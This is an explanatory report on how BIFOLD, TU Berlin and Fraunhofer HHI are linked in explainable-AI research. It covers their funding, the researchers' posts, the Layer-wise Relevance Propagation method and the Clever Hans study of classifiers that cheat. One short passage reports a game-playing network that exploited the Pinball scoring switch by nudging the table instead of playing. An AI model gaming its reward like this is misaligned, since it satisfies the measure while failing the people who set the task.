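# BIFOLD, TU Berlin and Fraunhofer HHI: how three Berlin institutions share their research on explainable AI

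## What are BIFOLD, TU Berlin and Fraunhofer HHI, and what formally connects them?

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of computer science that develops methods for showing why a machine-learning model gave a particular output, or what the model has learned. A neural network acquires its inner workings in training, unlike a machine that engineers build from modules with known functions, and Wojciech Samek notes in *Artificial intelligence* that the functions of its individual neurons remain largely unclear. Many XAI methods score each part of the input for its contribution to the output. Laid over a photograph as colours, these scores make a heatmap. The usual example of why explanations matter is medicine, where a doctor who receives a diagnosis without reasons cannot tell whether it was based on the tumour or on a label in the corner of the scan. Klaus-Robert Müller called the use of such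 black boxes in applications "a real absurdity" in a speech that BIFOLD published in 2020.

Much of Berlin's research on explainable AI (XAI) comes from one group of collaborators at three institutions. The Technical University of Berlin (TU Berlin) is a public university. The Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD) is an AI research centre inside that university, with the Charité hospital as its partner. The Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute (HHI) belongs to the Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft, a large German organisation for applied research. Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin lead the XAI group at HHI, while Müller and Grégoire Montavon work on the BIFOLD side. The two sides have written many papers together, but they have different employers and sources of funding.

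### The university and the institute inside it

TU Berlin is a teaching and research university funded mainly by the State of Berlin. Its most relevant part for this report is Müller's chair for machine learning, whose staff work closely with BIFOLD.

BIFOLD does basic research on machine learning, on the management of very large amounts of data, and on problems that involve both. BIFOLD counts explainable AI among its key themes. Legally and practically it sits within TU Berlin, whose president called it "an integral part of our university" when its permanent funding began. In TU Berlin's directory entry *Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD)*, the institute has its own office, graduate school and "agility programme", which pays for quick tests of new research ideas. (The directory files all of this under the database chair of Volker Markl, who directs BIFOLD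 together with Müller. That is probably a quirk of cataloguing.)

According to Fraunhofer HHI's *Strong in research & excellently connected* (2025), BIFOLD grew from 87 employees in 2022 to almost 240 in September 2025, including 92 doctoral students. BIFOLD's general description of itself still gives the number as more than 150.

### How BIFOLD came about

BIFOLD grew out of two centres at TU Berlin, both of which the federal research ministry funded for fixed terms. The older one, the Berlin Big Data Center (BBDC), started in October 2014 under Markl. According to Gauß-Allianz's *Infobrief Nr. 32* (2014), it was meant to merge machine learning and data management, which had until then developed separately. TU Berlin led a consortium with the Zuse Institute, the Fritz Haber Institute, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) and a Berlin university of applied sciences,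 today's BHT. HHI was an associated partner outside this core group, as was the Charité, according to BHT's *Berlin Big Data Center (BBDC)*. HHI then took part in the second phase, from October 2018 to September 2021, which Fraunhofer HHI's *BBDC* presents as one of the institute's own projects.

The Berlin Center for Machine Learning (abbreviated BZML in German) followed in 2018. TU Berlin (2018) announced about 8.5 million euros of federal money over four years, backdated to 1 August, with Müller as the centre's speaker and Markl as co-speaker. Explainability was already one of the centre's four priorities, with the aim of making machine-learning methods comprehensible enough to move from basic research into industry. DZHK, the German cardiovascular research network, reported that the Charité was a co-founder. HHI has a project page for this centre too, titled *BZML*.

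BIFOLD dates the merger of these centres to 2019 in its general description and to 2020 in its press release on permanent funding. The federal ministry, the Berlin government and the university publicly announced the merger on 15 January 2020 in TU Berlin's *KI-Leuchtturm in Berlin* (2020). The ministry added 18 million euros to the two centres' existing funding, which brought the federal total for 2019 to 2022 to more than 32 million euros. BIFOLD probably also gives 2019 as the founding year because this budget period began then. The State of Berlin contributed eight new AI professorships at TU Berlin and the Free University.

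All of this was still project funding. Permanent funding took another two and a half years, and BIFOLD's *Multi-Million funding for AI research "Made In Berlin"* describes the steps. On 13 November 2020 the federal government and five German states agreed to establish five national AI centres at universities. On 17 December 2021, after a scientific review, a joint committee decided how much each would get. Since 1 July 2022 BIFOLD has received 22 million euros a year, half from the federal government and half from Berlin. The permanent budget allowed BIFOLD to create permanent posts. By September 2025 it had five new professorships, four at TU Berlin and one at the Charité, with three more planned for 2026.

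The Charité's position changed at the same time. The press release on permanent funding announced that a cooperation agreement with the hospital would follow within days and turn BIFOLD into a "cross-university central institute". By the celebration in September 2022, which BIFOLD's *More AI for Berlin* describes, the Charité was BIFOLD's institutional partner. The Charité and HHI had both been associated partners of the Big Data Center in 2014. Of the two, only the Charité now has BIFOLD professorships and research groups.

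The national scheme allowed Fraunhofer institutes to be full carriers of an AI centre. The Lamarr Institute in Dortmund and Bonn has two universities and two Fraunhofer institutes as its formal carriers, according to *Die Kompetenzzentren im Überblick*, a comparison of the centres from the German science news service idw. BIFOLD's founders instead built their centre around one university and later added a hospital.

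### Fraunhofer HHI and its AI department

The Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft is a non-profit organisation, founded in 1949, whose task is to bring research into industry. It has more than 30,000 employees at 74 institutes and research units (Fraunhofer, 2026). Its biggest structural difference from BIFOLD is its funding. Base funding from governments covers at most a third of the contract research budget, and nine tenths of that funding is federal. The institutes must compete for the rest, through contracts from companies or publicly funded projects.

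Fraunhofer's *Finances* lists a total of 3.6 billion euros for 2025, of which contract research accounted for 3.2 billion. Industry brought in 966 million, including 198 million in licence fees, and publicly funded projects brought in 1,254 million. The institutes earned 71.1 percent of their operating budget from outside sources. These figures cover Fraunhofer as a whole, and the mix at a single institute can differ. Still, a department at HHI must keep finding clients and grants, and a federal project with TU Berlin is one way to do so, whereas BIFOLD can plan on its 22 million euros every year.

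HHI itself works on video, wireless communication, photonics, computer vision and AI. Thomas Wiegand and Martin Schell are the executive directors in Fraunhofer HHI's *Organizational plan* (2024). The AI department is fairly young. Samek had been building up a machine learning group since 2014, and HHI made it a regular department in 2021, as Fraunhofer HHI (2022) recounts. It has three groups, which Fraunhofer HHI's *Research Groups* introduces with their heads:

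- Explainable Artificial Intelligence, under Samek and Lapuschkin, develops techniques for visualising and interpreting how complex models reach their results. Lapuschkin has led it since 2021, according to Fraunhofer HHI (2024).
- Applied Machine Learning, under Jackie Ma, designs and tests neural networks for practical tasks.
- Efficient Deep Learning, under Karsten Müller, works on compressing neural networks and on distributed learning, where many devices train a model together.

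When HHI founded the department, BIFOLD welcomed it as a stronger link between its own basic AI research and HHI's applied research. The terms "basic" and "applied" describe the two institutions' funding models better than their research. Fraunhofer HHI lists the "theoretical and algorithmic foundations of machine learning" as a main focus of the department, and Markl described BIFOLD's work in nearly the same words in 2022. As part of Fraunhofer, the department also offers contract research and product development to paying clients.

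### Who belongs to BIFOLD

BIFOLD has two directors, Markl and Müller. In April 2026 it appointed three deputy directors: Begüm Demir, who works on satellite data; Konrad Rieck, who works on computer security; and Alexander Meyer, a heart surgeon and professor of AI in medicine at the Charité. All three already led BIFOLD research groups, and none comes from HHI.

Whether a team is part of BIFOLD depends on whether its head is a research group lead. BIFOLD lists both full and junior leads. Montavon is a junior lead, and two of the full leads, Meyer and Frederick Klauschen, are marked as Charité. Neither Samek nor Lapuschkin is listed as a lead. BIFOLD's list of its 14 research groups also doesn't include the HHI XAI group or any other HHI group. Two of the listed groups mention explainability in their descriptions, "Machine Learning", which covers interpretable methods, and "Explainable Machine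 Learning in Medicine". The other twelve range from database systems to the simulation of molecules.

BIFOLD also set up a scientific advisory board in May 2026. None of the four members listed in BIFOLD's *Boards & Committees* is from HHI either, but this means little, because an institute usually looks for such advisers outside its own circle.

BIFOLD gives the title of Fellow to researchers who work elsewhere, at the Berlin universities, the Charité and other research institutions in Germany and abroad. The benefits are clearest for Junior Fellows, who can apply for BIFOLD's agility projects or join them as partners, as BIFOLD explained when Christian Wressnegger, a computer security professor in Karlsruhe, became one in October 2025. The title therefore gives access to people and project money but does not make the Fellow's own team a BIFOLD group. BIFOLD's *Highly Cited 2025* (2025)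 lists Samek as "BIFOLD Fellow", with Fraunhofer HHI in brackets after his name, and Müller as "BIFOLD Co-Director".

HHI describes the relationship differently. It calls its AI department "part of BIFOLD" and also lists BIFOLD among the department's projects. The project entry, Fraunhofer HHI's *BIFOLD*, gives the dates "July 2018 – present", although BIFOLD did not exist in July 2018 and has not been a project since 2022. The nearest event is the start of the Berlin Center for Machine Learning a month later, so HHI may be counting from the time of BIFOLD's predecessors. The entry also lists 13 partners, including the other Berlin universities, DFKI and a second Fraunhofer institute.

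The two accounts are compatible if "BIFOLD" has two meanings. It can mean the institute at TU Berlin, which has a budget, directors and 14 groups and does not include HHI's XAI group. It can also mean the wider Berlin network that has formed around this institute and its predecessors, which HHI has belonged to since 2014. BIFOLD's leadership also uses the second meaning. When Markl welcomed the new HHI department, he spoke of a "large Berlin innovation network centered around BIFOLD".

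### Contracts, appointments and cooperation

TU Berlin and BIFOLD need no contract because BIFOLD is a unit of TU Berlin. The Charité takes part in BIFOLD under a 2022 cooperation agreement, whose text does not seem to be public. No similar agreement is visible between BIFOLD and HHI. If a general one exists, neither institute mentions it where it describes the other.

HHI's contractual ties come from research grants. Fixed-term federal grants funded the second phase of the Big Data Center and the Berlin Center for Machine Learning, and the last of these ended in July 2022. *X-SYS* (2026), a paper on Samek's publication list, acknowledges a federal "grant BIFOLD" with two grant numbers, so some money under the BIFOLD name has continued to support work on the HHI side. Such a grant pays for research over a set period but gives HHI no say in how BIFOLD is run.

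Samek's ties to TU Berlin and BIFOLD are personal appointments. TU Berlin made him professor of machine learning and communications from 1 May 2022. In *I want to move beyond purely 'Explaining' AI*, BIFOLD's interview for the occasion, he described plans for a special course within BIFOLD. The professorship makes him a member of the university and the fellowship makes him an associate of BIFOLD, while he heads a department at Fraunhofer HHI. These posts do not make his HHI staff university employees or his group a BIFOLD group, and a successor at HHI would not automatically inherit them.

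The remaining ties are cooperation between neighbours. BIFOLD, HHI, DFKI and the national metrology institute PTB work within a few hundred metres of each other on and around the Salzufer in Charlottenburg, and jointly present themselves as "Berlin AI Square". HHI helps run a forum there for showing research to companies and politicians, and BIFOLD had its official launch at that forum in 2020. When Berlin's economics senator visited in September 2025, BIFOLD presented its spin-off companies in the first part of the programme. In the second part, which featured the neighbouring institutes, HHI demonstrated Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, an explanation method that researchers from both sides had developed together.

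## Who holds posts in more than one of the institutions?

Of the five main senior researchers, Samek and Thomas Wiegand hold posts in all three institutions. Both work at HHI, where Wiegand is an executive director, and both are professors at TU Berlin and BIFOLD fellows. Müller has his chair at TU Berlin and co-directs BIFOLD, and Montavon leads a BIFOLD research group and is a professor at the Charité, but neither has a post at HHI. Lapuschkin appears to work for HHI alone.

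The posts come with different powers. A professor at TU Berlin teaches, examines and supervises doctoral researchers. Fraunhofer institutes cannot award doctorates, so a doctoral researcher at HHI must get the degree from a university. A department head at HHI can hire researchers with the department's outside funding. A BIFOLD group lead has a team inside BIFOLD, whereas a Fellow mainly gets access to people and projects.

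*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) lists one institution per author: HHI for Samek and Lapuschkin, TU Berlin for Müller and Montavon, and a university in Singapore for Alexander Binder. By the time of a later review of explanation methods (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020), Müller, Montavon and Samek had all added BIFOLD to their affiliations. Lapuschkin still gave only HHI.

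### Klaus-Robert Müller

Binder, Montavon and Samek were first connected through Müller, who held the machine learning chair at TU Berlin when they earned their doctorates there. Binder and Montavon finished in 2013 and Samek in 2014.

Müller also worked for Fraunhofer, according to BIFOLD's profile *Prof. Dr. Klaus-Robert Müller*. After completing his doctorate in Karlsruhe in 1992, he joined GMD FIRST, a computing research institute in Berlin, and headed its department for intelligent data analysis from 1995 to 2008. The institute became Fraunhofer FIRST in 2001. Müller became a full professor in Potsdam in 2003 and moved to the TU Berlin chair in 2006, so he held the chair and ran the Fraunhofer department at the same time for about two years. He therefore combined Fraunhofer and TU Berlin posts before Samek did, though at FIRST rather than HHI.

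The connection to FIRST continued after Müller left. In 2011 Binder, Samek, Müller and others entered a photo annotation contest as "TUBFI", short for TU Berlin and Fraunhofer FIRST. Neither Binder nor Samek had a doctorate yet. Samek's page on the Fraunhofer HHI website lists the entry among his publications.

Through his university chair, Müller can employ staff, teach and supervise doctorates. As co-director, he has a say in how BIFOLD develops. He previously co-directed the Berlin Big Data Center, so he has helped lead every stage of BIFOLD's history. He is also a distinguished professor at Korea University in Seoul and an external member of the Max Planck Society.

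### Wojciech Samek

Samek studied computer science at Humboldt University in Berlin and at two Scottish universities. His doctoral thesis at TU Berlin was about filtering the electrical signals (EEG) that brain-computer interfaces use, and Müller co-wrote several of his papers on the subject. He founded the machine learning group at HHI in 2014, the year of his doctorate, according to *Wojciech Samek*, a speaker biography from the Applied Machine Learning Days, a conference in Lausanne.

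HHI must have turned this group into the AI department early in 2021, because Samek already appears as the department's head in a news item of 24 March, linked from BIFOLD's profile *Prof. Dr. Wojciech Samek*. BIFOLD described him as a principal investigator in December 2020 and as a Fellow by March.

Samek writes that he is "jointly heading" the department, but it is unclear with whom. Fraunhofer HHI's contact page for the department, *People and Contact*, lists no second head. It does list Wiegand as executive director, so Samek may mean him. The word may also come from a description of the XAI group, which Samek leads with Lapuschkin, since the BIFOLD profile uses "jointly" for both the department and the group.

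Samek had already taught at TU Berlin for eight years when he became a professor there in 2022. His first listed course was a seminar on machine learning for biomedical engineering in summer 2014. He then gave the lecture "Cognitive Algorithms" every semester from winter 2015/16 to summer 2018, and two general machine learning lectures in 2020 and 2021. In an interview about his appointment, he told BIFOLD that he would like to teach a course on explainable and trustworthy AI. This presumably became "Responsible Artificial Intelligence", a two-part lecture that he taught every semester from winter 2023/24 to winter 2025/26.

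The professorship probably changed doctoral supervision more than teaching. Fraunhofer HHI's staff list shows 26 members of the XAI group below its two heads, and only one of them has a doctoral title. Many of the others are probably working towards a doctorate, which only a university can award. With a professor as its head, the group can supervise TU Berlin doctorates itself and does not need a supervisor from Müller's chair.

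Samek also said in the BIFOLD interview that he, Müller and Montavon wanted to extend their explanation methods beyond classification to tasks such as regression (predicting a number), segmentation (dividing an image into regions) and clustering (grouping unlabelled data).

### Thomas Wiegand and the pattern at HHI

Wiegand and Martin Schell took over the management of HHI in January 2014 (Fraunhofer HHI, *Prof. Dr. Schell and Prof. Dr. Wiegand assume the positions*, 2018). Wiegand works on video compression and helped lead the development of H.264 and H.265, two of the standards that phones and streaming services use to shrink video. According to Fraunhofer HHI, he heads the Chair of Image Communication at TU Berlin, so he too can teach and supervise doctorates.

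Thomas Wiegand's university and Fraunhofer posts are hard to separate by location. BIFOLD's profile *Prof. Dr. Thomas Wiegand* lists him at Technische Universität Berlin, Einsteinufer 37, which is HHI's own building.

Wiegand is more involved in explainable AI than his field would suggest. He has co-authored several recent papers from the XAI group, including *Attribution-Guided Decoding* (2025) with Lapuschkin and Samek. He and Samek have also worked together on compressing neural networks, and Samek says this work had "a considerable influence" on MPEG-7 NNR, an international standard for such compression.

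Slawomir Stanczak, who works outside explainable AI, has the same combination of posts as Samek. He heads HHI's department for wireless communications and networks, has been a full professor at TU Berlin since 2015 and is a BIFOLD Fellow, according to BIFOLD's profile *Prof. Dr. Slawomir Stanczak*. Samek's combination therefore looks like a usual arrangement for a senior HHI researcher rather than a special bond between two XAI teams. His case is special because he came from the TU Berlin machine learning circle and kept working with it.

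### Sebastian Lapuschkin

Lapuschkin, who heads the XAI group with Samek, published as Sebastian Bach until 2016, so his early work appears under that name. In the publication list that Fraunhofer HHI hosts for him, the 2015 paper on Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) is under "Bach S". Both names appear in 2016, and only Lapuschkin after that.

He has a doctorate in natural sciences (Dr. rer. nat.), but no university post is listed alongside his post at HHI. The MPI for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences' announcement of his November 2024 guest lecture, *XAI as a Tool Beyond Model Understanding* (2024), gave HHI as his only affiliation. His position lets him direct research and guide doctoral researchers day to day. Formal supervision usually requires a university appointment, so Samek probably does that within the group.

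### Grégoire Montavon

Montavon's posts have changed more than those of the other four. According to BIFOLD's profile *Prof. Dr. Grégoire Montavon*, he earned a master's degree in communication systems at EPFL in Lausanne in 2009 and a doctorate in machine learning at TU Berlin in 2013. He then seems to have stayed at TU Berlin for most of a decade. He gave it as his affiliation in 2016 and in the later review, where he named Müller's group. BIFOLD described him as a TU Berlin researcher in February 2021, when he, Müller, Binder, Samek and Lapuschkin won a best paper award from the journal *Pattern Recognition*.

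Grégoire Montavon was a guest professor at Freie Universität Berlin from 2022 to 2025, according to the university's page *Prof. Dr. Grégoire Montavon*. He also led a BIFOLD junior research group with its address in the university's mathematics and computer science department. BIFOLD's *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* lists five doctoral researchers in the group and two questions for its future work. The first was how explanations can help determine which data a neural network may handle alone and which require a human to step in. The second was how to model a complex real-world system with a neural network and then use explanations to find the parts of the system that people could act on.

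On 1 April 2025 Montavon became a BIFOLD professor at the Charité, with a new group called "Explainable Machine Learning in Medicine". BIFOLD announced that the group would belong to the German Heart Center at the Charité and be based on the hospital's central campus. Its task is to explain the kinds of models already used in diagnosis and medical research in ways that medical experts can understand and act on. Montavon called the work "a mix of basic and applied research".

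The group started with three medical projects:

- With researchers at LMU Munich and in Essen, it continues to look for markers in large and varied patient data that help to diagnose cancer or predict its course.
- With the heart centre, it is trying to find the clinical variables that predict how heart patients will fare.
- With the Max Delbrück Center, a Berlin institute for molecular medicine, it wants to infer large networks of genes that regulate one another.

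BIFOLD pays for the heart and gene projects through its agility programme. The professorship also allowed Montavon to take on two more researchers in the first months and to plan new courses that will teach the basics of machine learning and practical cases.

According to the announcement of the hospital post, the group will continue "a long-standing collaboration" on basic research with the TU Berlin machine learning group and HHI after the move. The planned topics are explanations for more complex models, checks that explanations remain reliable, and explanations in terms of abstract concepts or interactions between features. This is a statement of intent with no contract or budget attached.

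### Doctoral researchers and a colleague who left

Montavon's doctoral researchers Julius Hense and Lorenz Linhardt connect the Charité with TU Berlin. Both were in his junior group. Their BIFOLD profiles now list them in the medical group, which a Charité professor heads, but give their addresses at TU Berlin. Linhardt also works in Müller's machine learning group there.

Leila Arras is a doctoral researcher in the HHI XAI group and belongs to the BIFOLD Graduate School, according to BIFOLD's profile *Leila Arras*, and she has a master's degree from TU Berlin. Much of her work extends explanation methods to models that process text. Her publication list, Fraunhofer HHI's *Leila Arras*, goes back to a 2016 workshop paper whose co-authors include Montavon, Müller and Samek.

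Christopher Anders had no post at HHI. He was at BIFOLD and in Müller's group from November 2018 to June 2024, according to TU Berlin's page *Dr. Christopher J. Anders*, and finished his doctorate in 2024. In BIFOLD's interview *How to remove biases from neural networks*, he said his thesis looked for ways to find out whether a network has learned a bias and to remove it without retraining the whole model. But Lapuschkin was the last author of his main paper on this subject in 2022, listed after Samek and Müller. In machine learning, the last author is usually a senior researcher who guided the work. Anders moved to the research institute RIKEN AIP in Tokyo in July 2024, and another of his papers with Samek, Müller and Lapuschkin appeared in January 2026.

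Binder's career shows that members of the circle need not hold posts in Berlin. He wrote his doctorate under Müller, on recognising objects and other visual concepts in images, then spent most of a decade in Singapore, as an assistant professor at one university from 2015 to 2020 and an associate professor at another from 2021. Sources disagree about when he worked in Oslo. ScaDS.AI, the national AI centre in Dresden and Leipzig, puts Oslo before Singapore in *Explaining the Black Box* (2025). The University of Magdeburg's *Prof. Dr. Alexander Binder* puts it between the two Singapore posts. The second order is more likely, because BIFOLD's award notice of February 2021 places him in Oslo.

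Binder returned to Germany as a professor in Magdeburg in April 2024, and by October 2025 he had moved to Leipzig University and ScaDS.AI, one of BIFOLD's sister centres. He kept publishing with the Berlin researchers throughout these moves, including a 2023 conference paper with Lapuschkin, Montavon, Müller and Samek and a 2025 journal article with the HHI group.

The table lists the most recent known posts and leaves out degrees and earlier jobs.

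| Person | TU Berlin | BIFOLD | Fraunhofer HHI | Charité | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus-Robert Müller | Chair of machine learning (from 2006) | Co-director | – | – | Korea University |
| Wojciech Samek | Professor (from May 2022) | Fellow | Head of AI department (from 2021), co-head of XAI group | – | – |
| Thomas Wiegand | Chair of Image Communication | Fellow | Executive director (from 2014) | – | – |
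| Sebastian Lapuschkin | – | – | Co-head of XAI group (from 2021) | – | – |
| Grégoire Montavon | – | Research group lead | – | Professor (from April 2025) | – |
| Leila Arras | – | Graduate School member | Doctoral researcher | – | – |
| Julius Hense, Lorenz Linhardt | Doctoral researchers | Members of Montavon's group | – | Through Montavon's group | – |
| Christopher Anders | – | – | – | – | RIKEN AIP, Tokyo (from July 2024) |
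| Alexander Binder | – | – | – | – | Leipzig University and ScaDS.AI (from 2025) |

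## What did the groups invent together?

The Berlin researchers' best-known joint invention is Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which traces a model's output back to the parts of the input that produced it. Bach (now Sebastian Lapuschkin), Binder and colleagues introduced it in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). Most of the same people later worked out a mathematical basis for the method and used it to identify image classifiers that gave correct answers for the wrong reasons. Critics, also in Berlin, found that several versions of LRP largely ignore the later layers of the network they are supposed to explain.

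### How LRP works

A neural network computes its output layer by layer. Each neuron multiplies the values it receives by learned weights, adds up the results and passes on the sum, often after replacing a negative sum with zero. LRP starts from the finished output and works through the layers in the opposite direction. It treats the output score as an amount of "relevance" and divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

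R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) · R_j

R_j is the relevance of neuron j in the upper layer. z_ij is what neuron i in the layer below contributed to j, usually the value of i times the weight of the connection. The sum over k covers everything j received, so the fraction is i's share of j's input. Neuron i receives the corresponding share of relevance from every neuron it feeds.

Take a network with two inputs, whose values are 1 and 2, two hidden units and one output. The forward pass gives:

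- first hidden unit: 2·1 + 0.5·2 = 3
- second hidden unit: 1·1 + 1·2 = 3
- output: 2·3 + 1·3 = 9

The first hidden unit supplied 6 of the output's 9 and the second supplied 3, so they receive relevances of 6 and 3. The first hidden unit got 2 of its 3 from the first input and 1 from the second, so its relevance of 6 splits into 4 and 2. The second hidden unit got 1 from the first input and 2 from the second, so its relevance of 3 splits into 1 and 2. In total, the first input receives a relevance of 4 + 1 = 5 and the second receives 2 + 2 = 4.

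The total is 9 at every layer. Bach and colleagues based their definition of LRP on this conservation, so any rule that keeps the total constant counts as a form of LRP. They also showed that conservation alone does not guarantee a sensible explanation. For example, a rule could distribute the score in proportion to the absolute size of the contributions, but then no pixel could count as evidence against the predicted class. The rule above can give a pixel a negative score.

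In real networks, total relevance is conserved only approximately. Many neurons add a constant, called a bias, which absorbs some of the relevance. Scores can also become extreme when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. If a neuron with relevance 1 received 3 and −2.99, the sum is 0.01, so the rule assigns relevances of 300 and −299 to its two inputs. To limit such scores, Bach and colleagues add a small number ε to the denominator (or subtract it if the sum is negative). With ε = 0.01 the scores fall to 150 and −149.5, but their total is 0.5 instead of 1, so half the relevance is lost. In their tests on a large image network, a small ε gave finer heatmaps with more negative evidence, and a large one gave coarser, mostly positive heatmaps.

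They also proposed a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately and gives each its own weight. The simplest version counts only the positive contributions. Critics attacked this version most successfully.

LRP needs only one backward pass and no retraining, so the researchers could run it on a pretrained network with a modest processor. To check the scores, they flipped pixels in images of handwritten digits. The network's prediction deteriorated quickly when they flipped the highest-scoring pixels first, and much more slowly when they started with pixels that scored close to zero.

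### Who made it

The paper has six authors from HHI, TU Berlin, the Charité and two universities in Asia. All six helped plan the experiments and write the text. The table shows what else Bach and colleagues stated about each author.

| Author | Institutions | Funding | Other stated contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian Bach (now Lapuschkin) | HHI, TU Berlin | PROSEC project | Theory, experiments, code, figures, revision |
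| Alexander Binder | TU Berlin, Singapore University of Technology and Design | Federal economics ministry | Theory, experiments, code, figures, revision |
| Grégoire Montavon | TU Berlin | Employee of the TU Berlin machine learning group | Theory, experiments, code, figures, revision |
| Frederick Klauschen | Charité | Human Frontier Science Program | Figures |
| Klaus-Robert Müller | TU Berlin, Korea University | Federal economics ministry, Berlin Big Data Center, Korean research foundation | Revision |
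| Wojciech Samek | HHI, TU Berlin | Federal research ministry, project "Adaptive BCI" | Theory, figures, revision |

Bach and Binder contributed equally to the paper. Five of its six authors, including both from HHI, listed TU Berlin as an affiliation, so it was more the work of one TU Berlin group than of two separate teams.

The dates also suggest that the basic idea started at TU Berlin and the Charité, and that HHI joined when the researchers turned it into a general method. The authors submitted the 2015 paper in May 2014, the year in which Samek founded his group at HHI. Binder, Klauschen and Müller, none of whom worked at HHI, already had a patent application pending, with a publication number from 2013. It covered pixel-wise explanations for "bag of words" classifiers, an older kind of image classifier that counts typical local patterns. The 2015 paper extended these explanations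 to neural networks, and the authors filed a second patent application for the extension. The Big Data Center started only in October 2014, so it can only have funded the later stages.

### The theory behind the rule

Bach and colleagues conceded that their rule was heuristic. Dividing relevance in proportion to the contributions was plausible, but they had not derived this from anything more basic. Montavon, Lapuschkin, Binder, Samek and Müller derived it in *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition* (2017). This is probably the paper for which *Pattern Recognition*, the journal that published it, gave the five their award in 2021.

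A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a chosen point. It takes the function's value there and adds, for each input, the slope times the distance from that point. If the function is zero at the chosen point, only these terms remain, and because each belongs to one input, they can serve as relevance scores.

The 2015 paper had already tried this on whole networks, but a suitable zero point is hard to find. The nearest one may look the same to a person as the original image, and the difference between the two then explains nothing. Deep Taylor decomposition avoids the problem by expanding one neuron at a time and passing the results backward.

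In the worked example, the first hidden unit's relevance of 6 is twice its value, or 4 times the first input plus 1 times the second. It is zero when both inputs are zero. Moving from there to the actual inputs adds 4·1 = 4 for the first input and 1·2 = 2 for the second, the same scores that LRP assigned. The scores match because some LRP rules are special cases of deep Taylor decomposition, as Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*. The theory does not cover every LRP rule, and it works most naturally for those that pass on only positive relevance.

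### The horse classifier and other cheats

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unconscious cues from the people around it. Lapuschkin and colleagues used the name for models that give right answers for the wrong reason. They compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older technique based on statistics of small image patches. Both had excellent test accuracy on categories such as horses, trains and cars in PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs.

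The heatmaps for horse pictures were very different. The neural network relied on the horse and rider, whereas the Fisher vector classifier relied mainly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures carried a source tag naming where the photograph came from. The researchers then tested this directly:

- When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score fell markedly, while the neural network's decision hardly changed.
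- When they pasted the tag into a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

These tests are the strongest part of the study because they changed the images themselves, so their results do not depend on whether LRP is right. The model that relied on the shortcut was not a neural network, although the example is often described as one about neural networks.

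Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps by eye, so the authors also developed Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy). It computes an LRP heatmap for every image, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size and groups similar ones by spectral clustering. The clustering produces a sequence of numbers called eigenvalues, and large gaps between them indicate clearly separate groups, which a person then examines. SpRAy showed that the Fisher vector classifier recognised horses in four ways: by the horse and rider, by hurdles and other surroundings of riding, by the tag in upright pictures and by the tag in wide ones.

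SpRAy also showed that the neural network had learned to use the borders of photographs as a sign of an aeroplane. The researchers had filled in these borders because the network accepts only square images, and on aeroplane pictures the filling was mostly plain blue. Filling the borders differently strongly changed the network's output. The researchers had missed the network's use of the borders when they looked through heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand.

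The study also examined networks that had learned to play Atari games. A network playing Pinball had stopped using the flippers. Instead, it nudged the virtual table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely, which would probably end the game on a real machine. In Breakout, by contrast, the network learned a strategy that human players also use, digging tunnels through the wall at the corners. Heatmaps showed its focus moving from the ball and paddle to those corners during training.

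### Was LRP the first method of its kind?

In 2025, Fraunhofer HHI's *Horses, Airplanes and the Question of What Explainable AI Actually Explains* called LRP "the first method to systematically explain the decisions of neural networks". BIFOLD's article of the same title makes nearly the same claim. Further down, both articles narrow it to the first "general" method.

Without that qualification, the claim is wrong. In 2010, David Baehrens, Müller and others published *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, which explained single decisions by the gradient, a measure of how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each input. In their related-work discussion, Bach and colleagues treat this as a method for kernel-based classifiers, a different family of models, so it does not by itself refute a claim about neural networks. But it shows that Müller's circle at TU Berlin was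 explaining individual decisions five years before LRP.

The more direct counterexample is a 2013 paper in which Karen Simonyan, Andrea Vedaldi and Andrew Zisserman computed gradients with respect to an image's pixels and drew the result as a "saliency map" for a deep image network. The same year, Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus published a method that projects a network's activity back to the pixels, layer by layer. Ecologists had already compared ways of measuring the importance of a neural network's inputs in 2003.

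These gradient methods show what would change the score, whereas LRP divides the score the model gave among the inputs. In the worked example, the gradients are 5 and 2. Sensitivity analysis, which Samek and colleagues compared with LRP in 2016, squares them and gives the inputs 25 and 4. If the second input were 0, sensitivity analysis would still give it 4, while LRP would give it 0 because it contributed nothing to the score.

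For the basic rule, though, this difference is smaller than it looks. In the example, multiplying each gradient by its input gives 5·1 = 5 and 2·2 = 4, exactly the LRP scores. Several groups proved in 2016 and 2017 that this equality holds for a common type of network, and Müller co-wrote one of the papers. The new contribution in 2015 was therefore a general framework for dividing a network's score layer by layer, with a family of rules to choose from. A 2012 method had already divided a score exactly for one special type of bag-of-words classifier.

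Both texts attribute the invention to researchers at "TU Berlin/BIFOLD" and HHI, but BIFOLD did not exist in 2015. The paper acknowledges the Berlin Big Data Center, one of BIFOLD's predecessors. The slash probably reflects BIFOLD's present place inside TU Berlin, but readers could take it to mean that BIFOLD was involved from the start. Neither text mentions the Charité, although Klauschen was an author and had helped to file the earlier patent application.

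### Do the heatmaps depend on the whole network?

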